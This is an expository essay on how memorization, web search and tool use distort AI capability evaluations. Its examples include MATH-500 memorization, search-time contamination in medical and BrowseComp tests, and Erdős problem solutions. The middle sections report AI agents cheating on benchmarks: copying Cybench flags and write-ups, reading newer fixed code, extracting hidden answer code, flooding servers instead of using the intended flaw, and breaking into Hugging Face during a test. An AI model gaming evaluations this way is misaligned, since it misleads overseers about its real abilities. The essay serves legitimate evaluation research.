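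The most direct way to test whether a model remembers a problem is to hide the end of the question and ask the model to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing the full question. On newer problems from LiveMathBench, the figures were 0% and 2%. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

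The Qwen result is hard to explain without memory, but the method gives false alarms if researchers hide too little of each problem. When they showed 80% of the text, Llama 3.1-8B exactly completed 3 of 30 problems from a 2025 competition held after its release, presumably because such questions tend to end in stock phrases. Failure to complete the text is also weak evidence against memorization. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes this kind of test as precise but not exhaustive. It can miss a model that learned from a paraphrase or remembered a solution but not the question's wording.

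### How much memory adds to a score

Wu, He and colleagues estimated how much memorization affects scores on SWE-bench Verified by dropping problems whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. They kept a problem only if its fix was not in the project's code shortly before the model's training cutoff, which left 174 of the 500 problems for most recent models. The success rates of the ten best submissions fell by 5% to 12% of their original values, compared with 42.5% for the best GPT-4 submission, from 2023.

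Even the small recent losses are partly due to a harder mix of problems. The researchers kept 25 of the 42 problems that reviewers expected to take a person one to four hours, but only 57 of the 194 rated at under 15 minutes.

*BenchChecker* concludes that the benchmark can still reflect real progress, whereas OpenAI holds that further gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. They could both be right. The *BenchChecker* figures average over everything that models solved up to October 2025, most of which was within their ability anyway. OpenAI was concerned with the last few points still to be gained, where many of the problems have faulty tests.

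### When memory works outside the test

Remembering the answer to a MATH-500 problem is a test-only bypass, as memorising a single division would have been for the treasurer. Remembering a software fix can be more useful. Projects copy code from one another and people keep running old versions, so a fault can survive elsewhere for years after the original developers fix it. A model that remembers the fix can repair those copies. A model's memory of the fault is also a usable bypass for an attacker who wants to break into them, just as looking it up online would be.

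The model also has to recognise the fault where it occurs. Wu, He and colleagues examined 30 problems that all ten leading submissions failed even though the fix was probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the models had looked in the wrong part of the code. Chen and colleagues' disguised projects give some idea of how models cope when a known fault appears under unfamiliar names. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% of the problems in the disguised projects, compared with 72.8% in the originals. On one Django problem, an agent found the same fix in both versions, but it took 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original.

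### Hard famous problems and easy obscure ones

Evaluators often rate a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which mostly reflects the work of finding a solution. A model that remembers the solution avoids that work, and whether it remembers depends largely on how often the solution appeared in its training data. A hard problem discussed on thousands of web pages can therefore be easier for a model than a simple one that nobody has written about.

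The *BenchChecker* results fit this pattern. On problems rated as taking one to four hours, all ten leading submissions lost at least a fifth of their success rate once the researchers removed fixes that the models had probably seen. On shorter problems, most lost less than a tenth. Only 25 of the longer problems were left, though, so each loss on them amounts to two or three problems.

Models also fail problems that look much easier. The highest-scoring submission, which used Doubao-Seed, solved 19 of the 42 problems rated as taking one to four hours. It failed a problem that reviewers rated as taking under 15 minutes and that needed a one-line change, because it edited the wrong function. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested leading models on well-known elementary-school problems with one condition slightly changed, and some models' scores fell by more than half.

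Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered more than half of the MATH-500 problems with 40% of the text missing, which suggests that it remembered them from training. On randomly generated arithmetic, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models fell with every added step. An evaluator who used the arithmetic as a precursor task for competition mathematics would have underestimated the model's MATH-500 score, but might have been right about its mathematical ability. The same reasoning gives false reassurance when a model can complete a task from memory. For example, a model could fail to find a simple flaw in code written for the test and still remember how to exploit a well-known flaw in software that people have not updated.

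## Answers and fixes that agents find during a test

A model that has never seen a test can still find the answers if it can search the web while taking it. Suppose an agent is given a question from a medical licensing exam. It searches for some of the details and finds a study site where someone has posted old exam questions, including this one with the correct option marked. The agent submits that option without working out a diagnosis. This is called search-time contamination, and unlike training contamination, it can affect tests released after the model's training ended.

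Test designers often publish their questions so that other researchers can use them, and many do so on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Some designers restrict who can download a test, but anyone with access can upload an open copy, as Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) point out in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They describe an agent that worked out a wrong answer, found the official answer in such a copy, and submitted that instead.

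### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of material that an agent may come across:

- Benchmark metadata: the search results include an address associated with the test, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face or an exam-preparation site. The agent has not opened it yet.
- Question context: the agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the article on which the question was based, but not the answer.
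- Explicit answer: the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

Researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches and reads repeatedly before it answers, on six sets of medical questions. It found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, but to fewer than 3% of those from MedQA, which come from the US licensing exam.

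Only explicit answers helped consistently. On MedMCQA, the agent was right 84% of the time when it had found only metadata, and 62% of the time when it had also found question context. Wang and colleagues suggest that partial context can mislead an agent. The agent may also have searched longer on hard questions and so found more pages about them.

When the agent found an explicit answer, its accuracy rose quickly. On MedQA, its provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the step where it found the answer and 90% of the time at the next step, although the 8% counts steps with no provisional answer as wrong. Wang and colleagues put final accuracy at over 95% once an agent has retrieved the answer, however difficult the test, but their results for individual tests vary more. On MedXpertQA, one of the harder sets, the agent correctly answered 17 of the 23 questions for which it had found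 the answer, or 74%, compared with 41% on the whole set.

### How much copying adds to a score

Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. The largest effect was on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches turned up no trace of the test. This comparison assumes the two groups are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions, so copying them can have added at most two percentage points. The rest of the difference must come from weaker leaks, which did not reliably help, or from a difference in difficulty between the groups.

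Han and colleagues tested this more directly. On about 3% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, three agents from the search company Perplexity found copies of the exam, with answers, on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked those questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. With so few questions affected, the score on the full exam falls by at most about half a percentage point, though that could still change the order of two closely matched models. The check also missed copies on other websites. Scores fell too when the researchers limited searches to pages older than the exam, but this may have excluded useful new research as well as leaked answers.

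An agent may also find the answer to a question it could have answered anyway. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. An evaluator who discarded all 60 questions would greatly overestimate how much the leaks had helped.

Anthropic had a similar result on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require an agent to find information on the web. It corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions (0.9% of the questions) in a run that used several agents working together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the system still got eight of the 11 right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best run with a single agent, the new check flagged three solutions (0.2%) that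 the old one had missed. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning them, which may have been too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, also had 11 flagged solutions in its run with several agents, but it got only five of those questions right after Anthropic blocked the leaks.

Leaks can matter far more on other tests. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of leaks and other exploited shortcuts in 67% of runs on Frontier Science, a science benchmark from OpenAI. They also measured score inflation, which is an agent's score with a shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. Across the audited benchmarks where they could compare the two scores, inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

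### Write-ups and later versions of code

In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of cheating by AI models in its own past tests. One of these tests was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Each challenge hides a secret string called a flag, which competitors find by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle, then submit as proof. After a competition, people often post their solutions online, sometimes with the flags included. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of an online solution, and one in which o3 did.

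The review also covered SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs. In two cases, o3 read a newer version of the software in which the developers had already fixed the bug. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that such successes made up 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Both figures are lower bounds, since the review may have missed some cases.

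A later study of Cybench found much more cheating. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a web search tool and 23 of the challenges. With no rule against cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The models were newer than CAISI's, and the study defined cheating more broadly, as any attempt to find a solution online or to look for the flag in files on the agent's own machine, even if the agent got the flag another way. Research into general hacking techniques did not count.

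At least two models looked for answers to challenges they could have solved themselves, so subtracting the 78 passes would understate their ability. Kouremetis and colleagues also ran the challenges with an instruction to solve them legitimately. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 challenges but cheated on 11 of them, leaving eight clean passes. With the instruction, it passed 20 without cheating. GPT-5.4 went from two clean passes to nine.

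The same correction applies across all the models. With no rule, they passed 41.5% of attempts, but only 26.1% were clean passes, which suggests that cheating added about 15 percentage points. Under the strictest rule, which threatened automatic failure, clean passes rose to 34.4%. Comparing that rate with the original 41.5% suggests that cheating added about seven points. The models ran each challenge only once under each rule, so small changes for a single model mean little, but the gains for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 are larger than the researchers would expect from chance.

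How evaluators count these cases can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated how long a task takes a person when GPT-5.6 Sol has an even chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting every such attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them all as successes gives it credit for tasks it may not have been able to do.

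Attempts to cheat are common, though successful ones are sometimes rare. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests, often by searching for solutions. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face.

### Crashing a server without the intended flaw

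CAISI also found agents that got the required result by a different method, without looking anything up. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a known software flaw, called a CVE. The agent has to use the flaw to cause a particular effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding, but the scoring program checks only whether the effect occurred.

In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that exploited a flaw to trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data, and the server stopped responding. At least five models got credit on some of the 15 tasks without using the intended flaw, and these successes made up 4.8% of CAISI's logs for the test.

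These passes are false if the evaluators want to know whether a model can exploit a given flaw. But flooding the server was enough to take it offline, which is all some attackers want. An evaluator who assumed that such an attacker needed to exploit the flaw would have been wrong about the first premise of the rule-out inference.

Flooding a server can stop it from responding but can't retrieve a file from it, and a real server may have defences against floods that the test server lacked. People could already flood servers without AI models, so a model that can do it gives an attacker little new ability.

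### When looking something up is legitimate

CAISI calls any solution "cheating" if it undermines what the evaluator meant to measure. CAISI explains in the *Background* to the review that this applies regardless of the model's intentions or whether it broke an explicit rule. Shao and colleagues similarly note that an ordinary search can make a score meaningless even if it breaks no rules. Conversely, an evaluator may forbid a search that a real attacker would certainly make.

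Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) say in *CTFusion* that people in hacking competitions usually begin by searching the web for relevant techniques and similar cases, and that nobody considers this cheating. When the researchers gave an agent web search, its success rate on a set of old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Some of that gain could have come from legitimate research, but they also found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag and eight in which it used a write-up of the challenge. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag.

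The three questions from the opening section help to sort these cases.

| What the agent uses | Does it exist outside the test? | Can the actor use it? | Does it work when details change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer key or a copied flag | No | No | No |
| A write-up of a competition challenge | Yes, but the challenge itself is artificial | Yes, if the actor can adapt the technique | Sometimes |
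| A newer version of the code | Only if someone has already fixed the bug | Yes | Only where the same bug survives |
| A flood of data | Yes | Yes, even without AI | Only for taking weakly defended servers offline |
| A published exploit for a known flaw | Yes | Depends on the actor's skill and the agent's help | Wherever the flaw remains |
| Documentation or a general technique | Yes | Yes | Usually |

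A published exploit can let an agent bypass a sub-skill in real use as well as in a test, but an answer key only works in the test. An agent may find both in the same search. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that an agent built to test a company's defences may fetch exploit code from a public repository, and that such repositories can also contain solutions to the benchmark.

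Newer code is harder to classify. As CAISI points out, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up somebody else's future fix, so an agent that does this in a test has shown little about its ability to repair software. But the fix for a security flaw also reveals where the flaw was, and an attacker can read it and then look for systems that haven't been updated.

Medical research raises the same problem. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to search curated sources, found no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. On another test, PubMedQA, Wang and colleagues recorded leakage on 78% of questions. PubMedQA's questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, so the agent could find the articles that answered them. If the test is meant to measure how well a model interprets evidence, the article's conclusion gives too much away. But a doctor with the same question would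 want an agent to find that article.

Evaluators have to decide which of these abilities they care about before they set the rules. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the revised instructions for CVE-Bench let agents download the target software's source code, because human researchers often do so, but forbid them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can write an exploit from a description, but a poor way to rule out an attack on unpatched software, because a real attacker can use the exploit code that the rules forbid. A model could fail every task under these rules and still help someone find the right exploit, change its settings and run it.

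### Hiding the answers without closing the web

The simplest way to stop agents from finding answers is to cut off their internet access, and CAISI now does this for its programming tests. For its cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. It had seen agents use the web for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation or looking up numbers in FactorDB, a database used in code-breaking challenges. An agent that finds a large number's factors in FactorDB doesn't have to factor the number itself, but an attacker could do the same.

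According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AISI runs some tests in which it gives agents access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters to find out whether people could misuse the agents for cyberattacks.

Blocking web access does not remove answers stored on the test machine. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that all four agent benchmarks used to test the models were vulnerable to leaks, through either web search or the stored history of the code. The developers removed the history from the affected tests.

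Evaluators can also leave the web open and keep the answers off it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in one piece of software is exploitable in a program that uses that software. Security experts wrote the answers themselves and did not publish them, so an agent can read about the flaw online but can't find the answer. Lee and colleagues entered agents in live hacking competitions, before anyone had posted write-ups of the solutions. The agents solved 6.3% of these challenges, compared with 14.4% of older challenges. Leaked or remembered solutions may explain part of that gap, but the new challenges may also have been harder.

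Fresh challenges work well for measuring whether an agent can solve a problem with no public solution, but they can't measure how well it uses a public exploit. To assess the risk to outdated software, evaluators also need tasks with old flaws, real exploit code and web access, and they have to keep the flags where the agent can't reach them.

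## Open mathematics problems: found, remembered or solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, scattered across papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that numbers each problem and marks it "open" or "solved". When AI models started to produce answers to the open problems, mathematicians examined many of the answers to see whether the model had found an existing solution, remembered one or worked it out.

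### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT about it, and it pointed him to a published solution (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then looked for more such problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten problems for which GPT-5 located a published solution and ten others for which it located partial progress.

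Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, which lists the problems, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem.

GPT-5 was still useful for finding the existing solutions, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that somebody had already solved. Finding the paper is a usable bypass for someone who wants the answer, but a test-only bypass for someone testing whether a model can do new mathematics.

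### Thirteen answers from 700 problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Google DeepMind then gave the 700 problems marked open on the list to Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. An automatic check flagged 212 responses as possibly correct, and human experts were able to grade 200 of them. They judged 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, 50 were meaningless because they answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and the other 13 correctly answered the problem he had intended.

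Sometimes the error was Erdős's own. The website copied Problem 75 accurately from one of his papers, but he had misstated his question there. Aletheia correctly answered the problem as written, but this did not resolve the question he had meant to ask.

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 by how the agent seemed to have reached them. They listed two problems as solved autonomously, meaning that Aletheia's solution was the first correct one they knew of. One was problem 1051, about whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that grow so fast that, for some fixed c above 1, aₙ is larger than c raised to the power 2ⁿ from some point on. Erdős asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must by assuming that the sum was a fraction and showing that some number L greater than 1 would then have to satisfy L² ≥ L³, which is impossible.

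On three more problems, Aletheia was the first to answer one part of the question. Problem 654 is whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on a vertical line and half on a horizontal one, in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. Each point is equally far from both points of any pair on the other line, so no point has more than about three-quarters of n different distances. Feng and colleagues remark that the example is simple enough to make one wonder how carefully Erdős had thought about the problem. Aletheia also tried a harder version, which forbids three points on a line, and got it wrong.

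For five problems, Aletheia only identified a solution in the literature. Erdős and Donald Newman had settled problem 333 in a 1977 paper that predates the question. Aletheia repeated their argument and cited the paper in its last line. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, also tried the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how Barreto posted an AI-generated proof on Christmas morning 2025, believing that no model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before. A few hours later, another user pointed to the 1977 paper.

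Feng and colleagues called the last three cases independent rediscovery. In each case, Aletheia produced a correct solution without citing an earlier one, which people later found in the literature.

These counts changed in February 2026, when a revision moved problem 935 from the partly solved group to the rediscoveries. Aletheia's argument was correct, but experts already knew it well, and Feng and colleagues put it at the level of an exercise for graduate students. The revised abstract lists five new solutions and eight old ones. Removing problem 935 from the original five leaves four, the number that Quanta Magazine and Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, both report.

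Most of the 13 problems were not really open, so 13 out of 700, or about 2%, is not a success rate for solving open problems. It is also not a rate for finding lost solutions, since nobody knows how many of the other 687 problems have one.

### Rediscovery or recall

Problem 397 shows how hard it is to tell a rediscovery from a memory. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m, so that C(2) is 6, C(3) is 20, C(4) is 70 and C(6) is 924. Erdős and a co-author asked whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of such numbers to be equal, if no number appears twice. Aletheia found a recipe that gives a new example for every whole number from 3 upwards. The first is

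C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49).

C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so both sides come to 5,544 × C(49).

Two other systems used together, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, later found a solution too. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. People had discussed that problem on a public forum, where one called it "too easy".

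Feng and colleagues searched the agent's logs to make sure it had not copied the rediscovered solutions from a page it had opened. This check addresses search-time contamination but can't exclude training contamination, because a forum thread from 2012 could easily be in the training data and would leave no trace in the logs. Comparing scores on old and new questions can reveal memorization across a whole test, but not on a single problem.

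However, Liu notes that Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think, which had reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad in July 2025, so it could plausibly have solved a selection problem without the forum. Two independent solvers can also arrive at the same formula. The case remains undecided, but even if Aletheia did work everything out, solving a hard exam question is weak evidence that it could do research.

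Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" to mean that a model reproduces a published idea from its training without citing it, and with no sign of this in its reasoning. They think this very likely happened with problem 1089, which asks how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning mentions the 1983 sequel many times. Howlett credits Gemini with finding the 1981 remark, but Feng and colleagues themselves say that human experts found it after Aletheia had presented the result without citing it.

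A 2014 blog post contains essentially the same construction as Aletheia's solution to problem 659, but it leaves out one arrangement of four points that a full proof has to rule out. Aletheia's solution rules it out, so even if the model remembered the post, it must have worked out that step itself or taken it from another source.

### From problem 728 to the unit distance problem

Barreto and Price kept going after their Christmas mistake, and by 4 January 2026 they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle confirmed the proof was valid. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, though people found similar results proved by similar methods. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously".

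The two had also learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make a problem sound easier than it was. An evaluator who honestly described the problems as unsolved could have concluded that the model couldn't solve them.

In February, Howlett reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October, mostly through literature search, and that at least two proofs were original. Literature search was still the more common contribution months later. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which tallies a public record maintained by Tao, lists literature searches on 77 problems and AI work that built on published results on 37, as of 30 June. A problem may be counted in both categories.

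Success rates also remained hard to establish. In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) examined the nine and found that they were formal statements taken from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

Howlett's article had also stated that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and Erdős knew of grids with slightly more. He conjectured that the number could never exceed n¹⁺ᵉ, with an e that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model used algebraic number theory, which nobody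 had successfully applied to the problem, to construct arrangements for which e does not shrink to zero.

The model can't have retrieved a solution, because none existed. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so any discussion of it in the model's training data would have favoured the wrong answer. The model did use tools from existing mathematics. Will Sawin of Princeton University, who soon improved on the result, said humans had not come up with the idea but could have. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Within weeks, mathematicians including Bloom and Sawin had used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

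### The second half of 2026

In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof line by line. Liu reports that researchers in the field suspected some key ideas came from their own unpublished work. A Lean certificate can't settle such a dispute, because it guarantees only that the proof is correct, not how the model arrived at it.

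Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a test with a known number of attempts and no human help. Bloom chose 65 hard and interesting Erdős problems, which they turned into 68 conjectures in Lean. None had a known proof in August 2026. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no internet access, but it could consult an offline collection of older papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

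In further attempts, often with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five, including a disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. It also disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments. A model repeating one memorized solution would more likely have given the same argument each time.

A model can't recite the solution to a problem nobody has solved, but it can still adapt ideas it remembers. Adamczewski and Bloom borrow Tao's idea of a spectrum. The model reproduces a published solution at one end, and towards the other it recombines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it.

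On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts with 372 results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of them as full solutions and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He found the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as problems can be. The model had presumably learned the trick from the literature, but Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. He says mathematicians also work by applying known tricks where nobody had thought to use them.

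On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the latest count, from 2 December, djbinder (2026) found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025.

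### Judging a model by its route

People who believed Weil's announcement in October 2025 wrongly credited GPT-5 with original work on ten problems. Bloom's correction removed that evidence, but it didn't show that GPT-5 was incapable of original work. When a model can find a published solution to a problem, its success reveals little about how it would do without one. Evaluators therefore had to look at problems for which nobody could find an earlier solution. By January 2026, models had solved a few of these, though most of the proofs were easy.

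Even if GPT-5 could only retrieve solutions, later models would not necessarily have the same limit. A forecast that they would have failed by early January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728. A more cautious forecast, that models would solve only obscure problems by familiar methods, would have failed in May, when OpenAI's internal model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

If an evaluator had chosen "solves an obscure open problem without help" as a precursor task for "solves a famous one", the solution to problem 728 in early January would have been the warning. The famous problem was solved four and a half months later, on 20 May. An evaluator who tested every quarter would have seen the warning in time, but one who tested once a year could easily have missed it.

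## Code execution in place of arithmetic and symbolic reasoning

A model can also get around a missing skill by writing a program that does the work. The club treasurer's calculator did the division for her, so she only had to know which number to divide by which. A model is in much the same position when it has a code interpreter, which is software that runs a program and returns the output. For the club's budget, the model might write:

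```
yearly_budget = 7644
weeks = 52
print(yearly_budget / weeks)
```

The interpreter runs this and returns 147.0. The model reads the output and answers that the club can spend £147 a week. If the program crashes or the result looks wrong, the model can change the program and run it again.

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues) was one of two papers that established the method in November 2022. It took school-level word problems and replaced one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 23.1% of them when it reasoned in words and 61.2% when it wrote a program. *PAL* also compared Codex's written reasoning on 25 of these problems with its reasoning on the original versions. In 16 cases the two were nearly identical, which suggests that Codex usually understood the problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

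*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) found that having models write programs raised scores by about 12 points on average across several sets of mathematical and financial questions. A calculator that corrected the sums in the model's written reasoning helped much less. One advantage of a program is that it can repeat a step. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, but a loop of a few lines can do all 50.

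Both teams showed existing models a few examples. Researchers have since trained models to use an interpreter by rewarding correct final answers, according to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026). External tools can also handle logic. In Logic-LM, a system described in the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a model translates a question into formal logic and a separate solver does the deduction.

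### How models do arithmetic without a tool

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four language models to see how they answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They found that the models relied on a large collection of simple rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics", rather than the column method taught in schools or a memorised table of answers. Individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, each apply one or a few of these rules.

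One neuron, for example, became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Other neurons responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single rule picks out 158, but the rules together favour it, so the model gives that answer.

To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a problem.

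In Llama3-8B, the model studied most closely, more rule neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons together favoured the correct answer slightly less strongly. These results cover numbers up to about 1,000, which the models read as single units. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column method.

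Rules like these can work well on short problems but fail on longer ones. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two small Llama models to check sets of calculations with three-digit numbers. As the number of calculations grew, the accuracy of the one-billion-parameter model fell sharply, while that of the three-billion-parameter model stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

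### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

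If a model writes out the moves and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, regardless of what happened before, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 6 in a quadrillion |

To have an even chance with 15 disks, the model could afford only about one mistake in every 47,000 moves. But it could also write this program:

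```
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The program is the same length for 10 disks as for 15, and the interpreter carries out every step correctly. The model has to write five correct lines, plus one that runs the program with the right number of disks.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

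*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) argues that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have a basic limitation. It tested them on this puzzle and three others, all of which can be made longer without changing the rules. The models had no tools and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

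The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help, which suggests the difficulty lay in carrying out the steps rather than discovering them.

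*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely drafted, objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the simulator counted these attempts as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. The models had mostly failed by three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, so the correction does not remove the main result.

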